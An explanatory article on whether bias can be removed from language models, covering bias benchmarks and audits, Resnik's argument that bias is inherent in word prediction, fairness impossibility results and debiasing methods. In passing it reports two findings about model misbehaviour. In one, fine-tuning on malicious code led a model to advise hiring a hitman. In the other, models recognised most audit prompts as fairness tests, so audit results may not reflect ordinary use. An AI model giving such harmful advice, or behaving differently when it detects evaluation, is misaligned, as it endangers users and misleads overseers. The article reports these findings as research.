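# Can bias be removed from trained AI models? Debiasing, its side effects and the laws against algorithmic discrimination

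## What bias means in a language model and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do some of the tools that employers use to rank job applicants. Human writing is full of stereotypes, and the models reproduce many of them. For about a decade, researchers have worked on debiasing, which means changing a model's data, internals or instructions to reduce a bias. Governments increasingly expect companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but experts still disagree about whether a learned bias can be removed.

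Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model from 2024, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). They gave it the unfinished sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", and it offered five endings, three with "she" and two with "he". Ordinary English text would favour "she" more heavily, since most nurses are women. The researchers then amplified a pattern of internal activity they had labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked again. This time the model answered that the sentence typically continues with "she" or "her", and added a remark about stereotypes. The statistic was therefore still in the model, and training had presumably kept it out of the first answer.

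### Two stages of training

The model learns the statistic during pretraining, when it processes an enormous number of passages and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. After each batch of predictions, the procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

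Suppose that in the training text a certain phrase about a nurse is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. A model that gives each word a 50% probability receives an average penalty of 0.69. A model that gives "she" 90% and "he" 10% receives 0.33, the lowest possible average. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) stresses that the only measure of quality here is fidelity to human text.

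Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined the probabilities inside one such model, Apertus-8B-Base, for sentences of the form "After receiving their degree, Lisa wants to become a". With women's names, "nurse" and "teacher" were among the prominent continuations. "Doctor" was skewed towards men's names, 59 to 41, but "lawyer" was skewed towards women's names by about the same margin, so the skew does not always follow familiar stereotypes.

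Developers post-train a base model to answer questions, using examples of good answers, ratings of better and worse ones, or written rules. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested OLMo 3, whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy after every training stage. They had each copy write short stories about workers in 15 occupations without telling it the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.1 times after a last stage on tasks with checkable solutions. The example answers do not explain the shift, because they contained only 7.7% more female-coded words than male-coded ones, and their mentions of these occupations skewed male.

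Post-training had raised the number of women nearly everywhere, but the occupations still followed the old stereotypes. Across the copies, the odds that a nurse was a woman were 7.4 times as high as for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of the artist's.

The form of the request also affects how much bias a model shows. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for very short love stories about a nurse and supplied the opening "At the altar, the nurse and". Across about 200 stories, three other models acting as judges scored the nurse as female 92% of the time and male 2%. When Rios-Sialer added the words "his partner", the female score was still 12%, because some stories introduced a new man and made the nurse a woman he had met. This is a different Claude model from the one that split its pronouns three to two,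 so the comparison is loose. Still, a model's answer to a one-line question is weak evidence of what it will write at greater length.

### Four things called bias

People call all of these results bias, and they use the same word for at least four different things.

The nurse stories show a stereotyped association, a learned link between a group and a trait or role. Such associations also appear in routine office tasks. *ProText* (2026) had models rewrite passages that did not indicate anyone's gender, and the models added "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors.

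Bias can also mean treating otherwise identical people differently. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) gives the example of a woman who gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. A model can have a strong association and still show very little of this unequal treatment. In a second experiment by Gadhia and colleagues, the prompt stated the worker's gender. The base model had almost never made a carpenter a woman, but its stories about men and women did not differ significantly in how positive they were. On a measure of how favourably a text presents a person, women scored slightly higher than men, by a fifth of a standard deviation, while the gap between teachers and mechanics was more than two standard deviations.

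Groups can have unequal outcomes even when a model treats them the same. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether models rate job applications differently when only the applicant's name changes. In one part of the study, applications with typically Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with typically white names averaged 3.43. The researchers then found that their schedule had mistakenly assigned the weaker applications to the Black names. When they compared equivalent applications, the gap fell to 0.01. Unequal treatment can also produce equal average outcomes. A model that added a point to every woman's rating for nursing jobs and subtracted a point from every woman's rating for engineering jobs could give men and women equal averages while treating nearly all those women differently because of their sex.

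The fourth sense is political slant, a systematic lean towards one political side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an unslanted model as one that gives opposing viewpoints equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A model could answer every question about nurses without stereotyping and still write a strong case for one party's tax plan and a weak one for the other's. Developers measure stereotyping and political slant separately. For example, a June 2026 safety report from Anthropic lists one evaluation for political even-handedness and another for social stereotypes.

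None of these measurements shows by itself that anything is wrong. A language model that didn't favour some words over others would produce gibberish. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) compares this skew to that of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler could use the die to cheat, but it would be a good solution for a class whose teacher had challenged them to roll as many sixes as possible by any means.

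*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language technology. It argues that calling a pattern biased is a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. Many of the papers never did this. About a third showed no apparent ethical concern and often focused on performance instead, and 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. Blodgett and colleagues also separate allocational harm, where a system hands out jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harm, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. Thirty of the papers cited allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

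Someone who wants the nurse stories to match the workforce will compare the 92% with employment statistics. Someone who wants every child to be able to picture a male nurse may prefer an even split, and a third person may want the model to leave gender out until the user supplies it. No experiment can settle which of them is right, and a correction that satisfies one makes the model worse for another. Gadhia and colleagues use US labour statistics as a reference point but say explicitly that these are not a target.

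### How researchers test for bias

The simplest tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift". Over many pairs, a model with no stereotyped associations should favour the stereotyped sentence about half the time. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models*, list the best-known collections of such pairs, including CrowS-Pairs, with 1,508 examples, and the much larger StereoSet. The method measures fairly directly what a model learned in pretraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed commercial models mostly withhold. It also does not show what a chatbot will write for a user. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) did not use several of the collections because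 other researchers had found flaws in how they were built.

It instead chose the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of 58,492 questions widely used by developers and researchers. Each question is about a short scene with two people, and the possible answers are either person or "not enough information". A scene might have an older and a younger man trying to order a taxi on their phones, and the question might be which of them struggled with the app. In the ambiguous version, the scene doesn't show who struggled, so the right answer is "not enough information". The other version adds a sentence that supplies the answer, to test whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts the stereotype.

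*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the score for ambiguous questions as 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1), where r is the share of the model's definite answers that fit the stereotype. If a model correctly declines to choose on 80 out of 100 questions and picks the stereotyped person on 15 of the other 20, r is 0.75 and the score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10. A score of zero counts as balanced, but a model can reach it either by always declining to guess or by constantly guessing and going against the stereotype as often as with it.

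BBQ has other limitations. The original study ran each question once, but models do not always give the same answer twice. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which built a Filipino version, therefore ran the whole set 50 times and averaged the results. Scores collected through a programming interface also may not hold for the product the public uses, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found. BBQ is also multiple choice, and the UK government's *LLM Bias* warns that fill-in-the-blank and short-answer questions consistently bring out more bias. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which adapted a word-association test from psychology, found stereotyped associations in models that looked unbiased on existing benchmarks.

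A paired test measures different treatment directly by changing only the group that an input names or implies and comparing the outputs. Economists have long tested human employers this way, sending out fictitious applications under different names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency-room cases, each under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated the files one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked files in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, too little to distinguish confidently from no effect.

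These results are fairly good news about those five models, though the paper states some large reservations. When a model compared four copies of one file that differed only in the applicant's name, it declared a tie every time, but it did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described 89% of these comparisons as a test of fairness or bias, so the ties are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The study therefore also disguised the test by mixing files of different quality. The largest effect in that version was the advantage of being listed first, which was about twice the size of the largest group difference, although the data cannot rule out that the two are equal. For lending and emergency care, the ranking tests were too coarse to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier benchmark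 had reported. A name is also a weak cue to race or gender, which a real applicant may also reveal through dialect, a photograph or a direct statement.

Audits of real decisions avoid that artificiality because they examine what a system did to actual people. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that many US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to Edenberg and Wood, its scores were only slightly less predictive for Black men than for white men. But it wrongly flagged many more Black defendants as risks and wrongly cleared more white ones. Both findings are correct, so whether COMPAS was fair depends on which of them one thinks should count. Edenberg and Wood cite a survey of 21 definitions of fairness, and mathematical results showing that a system often cannot satisfy even two or three of them together. The records used to determine who reoffended are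 also imperfect, because they depend partly on who was caught, and police re-arrest people more often where there are more police.

### Chatbots, scoring systems and the law

COMPAS is a scoring system, not a language model. A scoring system takes in a file on a person and returns a number or a verdict, such as a credit score or a place on a shortlist. Many are statistical formulas fitted to past outcomes. A chatbot returns open-ended text, and the harm it does is more often representational. But a chatbot can also be used for scoring, as when a manager pastes in résumés and asks for grades. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about one organisation in four uses automation or AI in hiring. Laws against algorithmic discrimination can apply to both kinds of system because they concern the decision about the person. The remedies differ, though,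 because an engineer can delete the column for sex from a credit formula, while a language model has no such column to delete. Even in the formula, other columns may still reveal a person's sex, as a ZIP code often reveals race.

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A hospital that uses a model to shortlist nurses would be doing this if the model scored a résumé lower because the name was Daniel rather than Danielle. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. Suppose the model ignores names but rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. This rule will turn away more women if more women have taken time off to raise children. The hospital's defence would be that the job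 requires recent experience.

These two legal categories match the four senses of bias only roughly. Disparate treatment resembles what paired tests look for, but Emory and Grossman describe it as intentional, and what happened to Daniels did not require anyone at the hospital to intend it. Disparate impact depends on whether outcomes are unequal and, if so, whether there was a good reason for them. A love story with a female nurse or a lopsided essay about taxes falls under neither category unless a similar bias affects a decision about a person.

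There are three main views on whether bias can be removed from a trained model. Resnik holds that harmful bias is inherent in language models as developers now build them. Others think engineers can measure and reduce it; the UK government guidance calls bias "fundamentally unavoidable" and then sets out thresholds, monitoring and fixes to manage it. The third view is that debiasing distorts a model's outputs, because it makes them misrepresent patterns the model had learned accurately. Proponents of these views disagree about whether debiasing removes an association or only hides it, how often it overshoots or damages something it was not aimed at, and whether fairer outputs have to be less accurate.

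## The case that bias is inherent in next-word prediction

The claim that a machine trained on human text will learn human bias is older than chatbots. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested it on word embeddings, an earlier technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. A program computes the numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The embeddings in this study came from about 840 billion words of web text.

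The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure and psychologists treat faster sorting as a sign of a mental link. They replaced speed with the similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. For each flower name, they took its average similarity to pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to unpleasant ones. They did the same for insects, then divided the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation across all the names, which gives a score of at most 2. The score was 1.50 for linking flowers more than insects with pleasant words, and 1.41 for linking European American names more than African American names with them. It was 1.81 for linking male names with careers and female names with family. The embeddings reproduced every human bias the researchers tried to reproduce.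 They also contained accurate facts. Across 50 US occupations, the link between a job title and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in the job.

The same procedure had thus recovered a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and a labour statistic, and no one could tell from the numbers alone which was which. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) called prejudice "impossible to eliminate purely algorithmically". They reasoned that only its harmful consequences distinguish it from everything else a program learns.

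### Resnik's argument

Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, takes this reasoning further in a September 2025 position paper in *Computational Linguistics*. He thinks harmful bias follows from what a language model is designed to do, and writes, "There is no bug to be fixed here."

The argument starts from the training objective, which favours a model that copies the patterns in human text, including skewed ones. Resnik traces these patterns to things no reader can see directly, such as writers' grammar, their sense of how objects move and their beliefs about other people. Resnik would find it "shocking" if models as good as today's had not picked up a lot of this, though a program could in principle predict text without capturing any of it. Resnik also says that "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks", including racial and gender stereotypes and misinformation that people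 treat as fact.

The next step is that training on word prediction gives a model no means of sorting the good from the bad. Resnik illustrates it with three statements, all of them true of nurses in the United States today:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- Nurses often wear blue on the job.
- Nurses often wear dresses to formal events.

Being a healthcare worker is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue is only a current habit among nurses, but nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. Wearing dresses is also only a current habit, yet at a party it would be wrong to treat women in dresses as more likely to be nurses than men in suits. In the training text, all three facts appear in the same form, as words that occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society is currently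 arranged, and learning either pattern lowers the model's training penalty equally.

Readers disputed the party example in the comments when the linguistics blog Language Log discussed a draft in its June 2024 post *Stochastic parrots extended*. Philip Taylor imagined a party attended only by surgeons and nurses. In the UK, 91% of nurses and midwives are women, while male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. Taylor asked why it would be wrong to think that a woman at this party was probably a nurse. Resnik replied that this was "at minimum a subtler point" and offered a different case, in which a bank refuses an applicant solely because members of the applicant's group default on loans more often. The bank has ignored the applicant's own income, savings and history.

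That reply explains what is wrong with a bank that looks at nothing else, but not what is wrong with one that considers income and history and also deducts points for the applicant's sex, which most people would object to as well. Still, the exchange supports Resnik's main point. Taylor and his critics had the same statistics and disagreed about whether it was acceptable to use them, so the statistics could not have settled that question.

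### A formula for bias

Resnik also gives a formal definition of bias, as the tendency to act on prior information instead of the case at hand. It compares the probabilities a system gives to its possible outputs before it sees the input with the probabilities it gives afterwards. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are identical. Bias is the inverse of this number:

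B = 1 / D(probabilities given the input ‖ probabilities ignoring the input)

Suppose a system starts by giving "she" 90% and "he" 10% for any nurse, then reads that this nurse's name is Daniel. If it moves to 10% for "she" and 90% for "he", the divergence is about 1.76 and the bias 0.57. If it moves only to 50% for each, the divergence is 0.51 and the bias about 2. If it doesn't move at all, the divergence is zero and the bias infinite.

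Bias in this sense is not necessarily bad. Resnik defines harmful bias by comparing a system's output with the output it would have given without any of the information it ought not to use, such as an applicant's race. The published formula takes the inverse here too, which looks like a mistake, because a system that ignored race completely would then have infinite harmful bias. Without the inverse, the formula fits Resnik's description and comes close to what a paired test measures. By this measure, a model could contain any number of stereotyped associations and still have no harmful bias in a given task, provided they didn't affect its output.

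### Why Resnik expects post-training to fall short

Developers try to do this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretrained model writes sample answers, and people rank them or mark them as good or bad. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher.

Resnik's first objection concerns the raters. In one well-known project, the developers told them to mark down "abusive, threatening, or offensive language", but people disagree about what is offensive, and a phrase that is acceptable among members of a marginalised group may be offensive elsewhere. The developers also choose the raters and write the instructions. In Resnik's view, the procedure replaces the poorly understood biases of an enormous number of writers with the biases of a few people, which are also poorly understood.

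Norms also change. Wearing glasses carried a stigma in the 1930s, and people stopped shaking hands within weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that developers corrected last year reflects what was considered acceptable at that time.

Finally, developers deliberately keep the post-trained model close to the original, because a model trained for high ratings without this restraint can drift into gibberish. Resnik doubts that they can remove the stereotypes while keeping everything else. A language model can link two things that rarely appear together in text. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, for example, both occur near the word "outnumbered", because both involve a few fighters facing a vast army. Stereotypes can rest on long chains of such indirect links, which nobody can list. Resnik cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training models to write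 malicious computer code also made them give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One model's advice to a user fed up with their husband was to hire a hitman. Resnik compares removing bias to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else, and cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models that produced positive descriptions of Black people still showed prejudice against their dialect.

A 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that fine-tuning offers "no global guarantees." It changes a model's responses to the kinds of input it covers, but the new preferences largely disappear outside that range.

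The difficulty of separating stereotypes from useful knowledge is the most serious of these objections, because better instructions would not remove it. The objection about raters shows that post-training is not neutral, but it doesn't rule out that the result is better than the original model. Raters told to penalise racial abuse will probably handle that subject better than the average web page does. Changing norms are a reason to update models regularly, and the norms behind discrimination law change more slowly than handshake etiquette.

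### Separating meaning from association

Resnik would therefore change how models learn. Linguists distinguish a word's conventional meaning, which stays stable for a long time, from what it conveys in a particular context. The conventional meaning of "nurse" includes healthcare but not gender. If a model stored the two separately, its developers could write rules about which kind of information each decision may use. Researchers already use the distinction to detect prejudice. Card and colleagues measured the dehumanisation of immigrants in political speeches by looking for contexts in which a word like "Mexican", which by definition refers to human beings, appeared with associations suited to vermin or disease.

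Researchers disagree about whether meaning can be separated from association. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP post announcing the 2016 draft, Narayanan wrote that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing a model therefore damages its representation of language. The computer scientist Hal Daumé objected in the comments that gender is correlated with the word "nurse" but is not part of its meaning. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have about its use. On that theory, words have no separate core of meaning that Resnik's models could store.

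Even if Daumé and Resnik are right, the remedy would solve only part of the problem. It would separate the fact that nurses are healthcare workers from facts about their clothes, but not blue uniforms from dresses, since neither is part of the meaning of "nurse". Somebody would still have to state that one inference is acceptable and the other is not. Resnik acknowledges this and wants the rules to come from open and well-informed moral reasoning. As with the raters, it would then matter who makes the rules and how often they revise them. The advantage over post-training would be that outsiders could read the rules.

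Resnik presents this as a starting point and has not built such a model. He told the university's news service, Maryland Today, that he thought fundamental changes were unlikely given the money already invested in the current approach (*To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*).

### Can a model tell the difference after all?

Nobody seems to have published a full rebuttal. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) repeats Resnik's premise and his fable of the scorpion that stings by nature, but then proposes a correction applied while the model generates text, a kind of repair Resnik considers inadequate. The education researcher Stephen Downes questioned the premise itself because he was not convinced that models have no way to distinguish between patterns that come from definitions and patterns that are merely statistical.

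Resnik includes this objection at the end of the paper, with others from reviewers and colleagues, and admits he has no proof. He argues that anyone who disagrees should offer a counter-argument or evidence. He says that asking a model to explain the distinction isn't enough, because its answers may not reflect what goes on inside it.

A fairly good counter-argument is that human text also includes a great deal of writing about which assumptions are unfair, and a model has to learn something about that to predict it. Harald Korneliussen, a reader commenting on the Princeton CITP post, noted that a rant against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in a word embedding. That was true of a method that counts neighbouring words, but a modern language model takes account of the whole passage, so a stereotype and a complaint about it can have different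 effects. The pattern of activity inside a model that Anthropic's researchers labelled "gender bias awareness" is some evidence that the model represents the subject, though not that it sorts acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing factual gender, as in "The woman is nice, isn't", with stereotyped gender, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't", in two small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected gender an average probability of 91% on factual prompts and 68% on stereotyped ones. Simple word counts would also produce this difference, since "she" follows "woman" more reliably than "nurse".

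The researchers then searched for circuits, the smallest sets of internal connections that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour on a task. The circuits for factual and stereotyped gender overlapped heavily. One circuit they found using stereotyped words reproduced all of Llama's performance at inferring gender from pronouns. Switching off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions lowered the 68% to 47%, but it also lowered the 91% to 80%. This is roughly what Resnik would predict, at least for small models and English sentences.

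*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) had more success in separating stereotypes from factual gender. Its algorithm used 219 job titles that people had rated as stereotypically male or female, along with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen", where gender is part of the meaning. It edited the model's weights to weaken the influence of the job titles on pronouns while protecting that of the pairs. In Llama 2 13B, the effect of stereotypes fell by half and that of factual gender by about a third. An older version of the method without the protection had cut the effect of factual gender by half, though it reduced the effect of stereotypes somewhat more than the new version did.

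The separation is therefore partly possible after training, which is evidence against Resnik's claim that attempts to reduce bias cannot get around the problem. But the distinction came from people who had sorted the words beforehand. Resnik seems right that the training objective doesn't supply the distinction, but too pessimistic about whether anyone can add it later.

### Does a model have to act on what it has learned?

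Resnik shows convincingly that models absorb stereotypes in pretraining. The inference that their decisions will therefore be biased is weaker, and the researchers who first reported the effect did not draw it. Caliskan and colleagues recommended spelling out what behaviour is acceptable, for instance by pairing a component that learns from text with explicit rules of conduct. In the Princeton CITP post, Narayanan compared this to the way people learn not to act on their implicit biases, and proposed leaving the machine's knowledge of language alone while changing "how or whether it acts on that knowledge". Resnik's diagnosis is much the same, but he recommends changing what the model knows instead.

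Resnik answers the point that people are biased too. He writes that society has long experience of human prejudice and ways to counter it, while users have little idea what to expect from a language model. Bias in a model is also part of its design, which companies can change. This is a good reply to anyone who uses human prejudice as an excuse, but it doesn't address Narayanan's comparison, since a doctor who knows that most nurses are women can still treat a male nurse properly.

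Tests of finished models have had mixed results. OLMo 3's stories still followed stereotypes about nurses and carpenters after post-training, but the names on the files barely affected the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited. By Resnik's own definition, that audit found little or no harmful bias, whatever associations the models contained.

Good test results alone would not satisfy Resnik. When asked what evidence would change his mind, he says the question shouldn't be solely empirical. Doctors trust a new cancer therapy partly because they understand how it works and so know which side effects to look for, but nobody understands language models that well. Wanting that understanding is reasonable for safety, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because even a thousand unbiased answers hardly offset a biased one. Resnik also concedes that he found very few systematic studies of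 harm to actual people. Nearly all the research tests models on invented cases. But he argues that evidence of potential harm is enough to delay a drug, and that even a toaster oven needs a safety label before an American shop will sell it.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about what developers can guarantee. Developers who can't see where a model's stereotypes are can't promise that none will affect a decision, even though word prediction doesn't force the model to act on every stereotype it has learned. Resnik also limits the claim to general-purpose models that learn only from a huge, largely unselected body of text. He accepts that the conclusion could change if developers selected the text more carefully or grounded the model in something other than text.

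### Fairness for a general-purpose model

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) also deny, in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, that anyone can offer such a guarantee, but their reasons have less to do with word prediction. They asked whether a general-purpose model could meet the definitions of fairness that researchers had developed for narrow systems, such as credit scoring.

The simplest definition, fairness through unawareness, requires that the system not receive the sensitive trait as input. Ordinary writing is full of such traits, and removing them changes what readers can learn from the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If an editor replaces "Portugal" with "a country", readers can no longer infer that Alice probably went to Brazil. Models can also infer people's age, location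 and gender from their Reddit posts, so deleting explicit mentions would not be enough.

A stricter approach, fair representations, removes everything that would reveal a sensitive trait from the system's internal data. That may suit a lender, but people use the same language model both to draft an email about a dispute in which gender matters and to get medical advice that depends on whether the patient is pregnant. A model with no information about sensitive traits would be of little use for either task.

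Group fairness measures compare statistics between groups, such as the share of applicants a system accepts or how often it makes mistakes. These measures can conflict, but Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot satisfy even one of them in every setting. A court can check a tool for predicting reoffending against the people in its own district, but a chatbot has no such fixed population. Lechner and colleagues had already proved that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on.

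Two further definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, so the difference between two outputs must not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two people. Someone has to define that distance, and a definition based on income and debt makes no sense for feedback on an essay. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same result if their race or sex had been different. Since a different race might also have meant a different school or neighbourhood, testing this requires a causal theory for each task. Changing the name or dialect in a prompt is only a rough substitute for changing the person's race or sex, which also limits paired tests.

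Researchers who study search engines also ask whether a system is fair to the people who supply its content. If a user asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, it can give each shop a reasonable chance of being mentioned. If the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may draw its answer from several websites without sending visitors to any of them, which leaves no exposure to share fairly. Finally, combining fair systems does not guarantee a fair result. A chatbot and an image generator might each pass a fairness test alone but fail when one writes instructions for the other.

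Most of these problems come from using one model for many purposes, so they would remain even if the training text were free of prejudice. But the paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Anthis and colleagues show that nobody can certify a model as fair in general, but a hospital that uses a model only to shortlist nurses has a known set of applicants and a known decision, so it can calculate the group measures like any other employer.

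They therefore recommend that developers release information about how people use the models, and that evaluators design tests around a particular use and the harm it could do, with the people affected taking part. There are too many uses to test by hand, so they suggest having AI systems help, but warn that an AI evaluator could repeat its own blind spots. They also think models may one day follow a general instruction to be fair in any context.

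Poibeau (2024) reaches a similar position in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*. He starts from the premise that there is no neutral standard to correct a model towards, so debiasing always expresses somebody's point of view. The engineers and regulatory experts he interviewed, a small group by his own account, preferred to regulate applications rather than the underlying models. That approach depends on how fair a system can become at a particular task, which Anthis and colleagues left open.

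## The case that bias can be engineered down

People who think engineers can reduce bias often begin by comparing software with human decision-makers. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Mullainathan (2019) contrasts two studies of racial discrimination that he co-wrote. In the first, from 2004, researchers answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés, half of which had distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more calls for interviews. The second study found that a program US health systems used to choose patients for extra care rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients.

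The résumé study took months of faxing applications and waiting for employers to call back, and it showed only that employers were biased on average, not which firms were at fault. In the health study, the researchers could in effect test hundreds of thousands of times how the program would handle a patient. They traced the bias to the designers' use of the cost of care as a measure of sickness, because American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients who got extra help.

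Mullainathan and his colleagues built a prototype without the flaw, as did the manufacturer. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the corrected algorithm was fairer and more accurate, though the researchers had warned that their findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. Nobody has a comparable fix for hiring managers, and Mullainathan writes that training people about their implicit biases seems to have a modest effect at best.

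### Inspecting a program instead of a person

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2019) develop this into an argument about law. They concede that nobody can work out what a complex program will do just by reading its code. But a court that wants to explain a gap in hiring rates can have someone change one fact about an applicant, run the program again and compare the results. A manager can't reliably say how an interview would have gone if the applicant had been a man, because people lie about their motives and often don't know them.

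Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past cases. People choose the past cases, the outcome to predict and the facts about applicants that the trainer can use. An investigator can examine each choice separately. If a police force hiring officers chooses arrests as the outcome, for example, the screener will give higher scores to applicants who are likely to make many arrests than to those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. The investigator may also find that a gap between groups comes from outside the program, for instance from unequal schools.

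Reducing bias sometimes requires giving the program more information about race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils than their work deserves. Only a program that has data on applicants' race can learn that these pupils get better college grades than would be expected from their letters, and adjust its predictions. Discrimination law is often meant to prevent this use of race, and Kleinberg and colleagues say it is not entirely clear how the law applies in such a case.

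They expect large benefits if regulators get the rules right. They cite a study of decisions about whom to jail before trial in New York, in which an algorithm could in principle have reduced the number of people jailed by 42% with no increase in crime. But their argument depends on companies being required to store the training data and a record of the design choices. Without that requirement, they think discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States did not have the necessary regulation.

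The argument applies only partly to language models. Kleinberg and colleagues limit it to screening tools built from fixed, stored data, and say that other kinds of algorithm need their own analysis. A language model that grades résumés is easy to experiment on, as the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran showed, but finding and repairing the cause of a bias is harder. The health program had one badly chosen target, which engineers could replace. A language model's target is the next word in a body of text, and changing that would mean building a different kind of system. Engineers who want to keep the model therefore have to work on its training text, its weights, its internal activity or its instructions.

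### How the main methods work

The most direct method is to change the training text. Developers can filter out passages that express prejudice, or balance the text by adding a copy of each relevant sentence with the group changed, such as "The nurse finished his shift" for "The nurse finished her shift". Since the model copies the proportions in its text, equal proportions should lead it to give the groups equal probabilities. But changing the text for a finished model means repeating pretraining, which is extremely expensive.

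Training the finished model a little further on counterexamples takes less computation. The simplest version trains it to predict the next word in a small, balanced set of sentences. Another, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of sentences and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, tried both on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. With next-word training, it was hard to bring the model down to an even split between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Preference training reached an even split, but without careful control it would have gone on to reverse the bias.

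Other methods work on the activity inside the model. While it processes text, a model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. Researchers can collect these lists for sentences that differ only in gender and look for a direction that separates the two sets. If *h* is one of the lists and *v* is that direction, written as a list of length one, they remove the gender component like this:

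h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far *h* extends in the direction *v*. In an example with only two numbers per list, if *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8, or 2. Subtracting twice *v* from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. The part of *h* at right angles to *v* is unchanged.

Gender may still leave traces in other directions. *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes one method that repeats the search and removes each further direction it finds. The subtraction can also remove information the model needs. When Korkmaz and colleagues used a related method to remove gender from the sentence representations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a score for the overlap between its answers and reference answers fell from 0.42 to 0.04. Newer models and more careful choices of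 direction may do better. Karvonen and Marks have applied a similar subtraction to models that screen job applicants.

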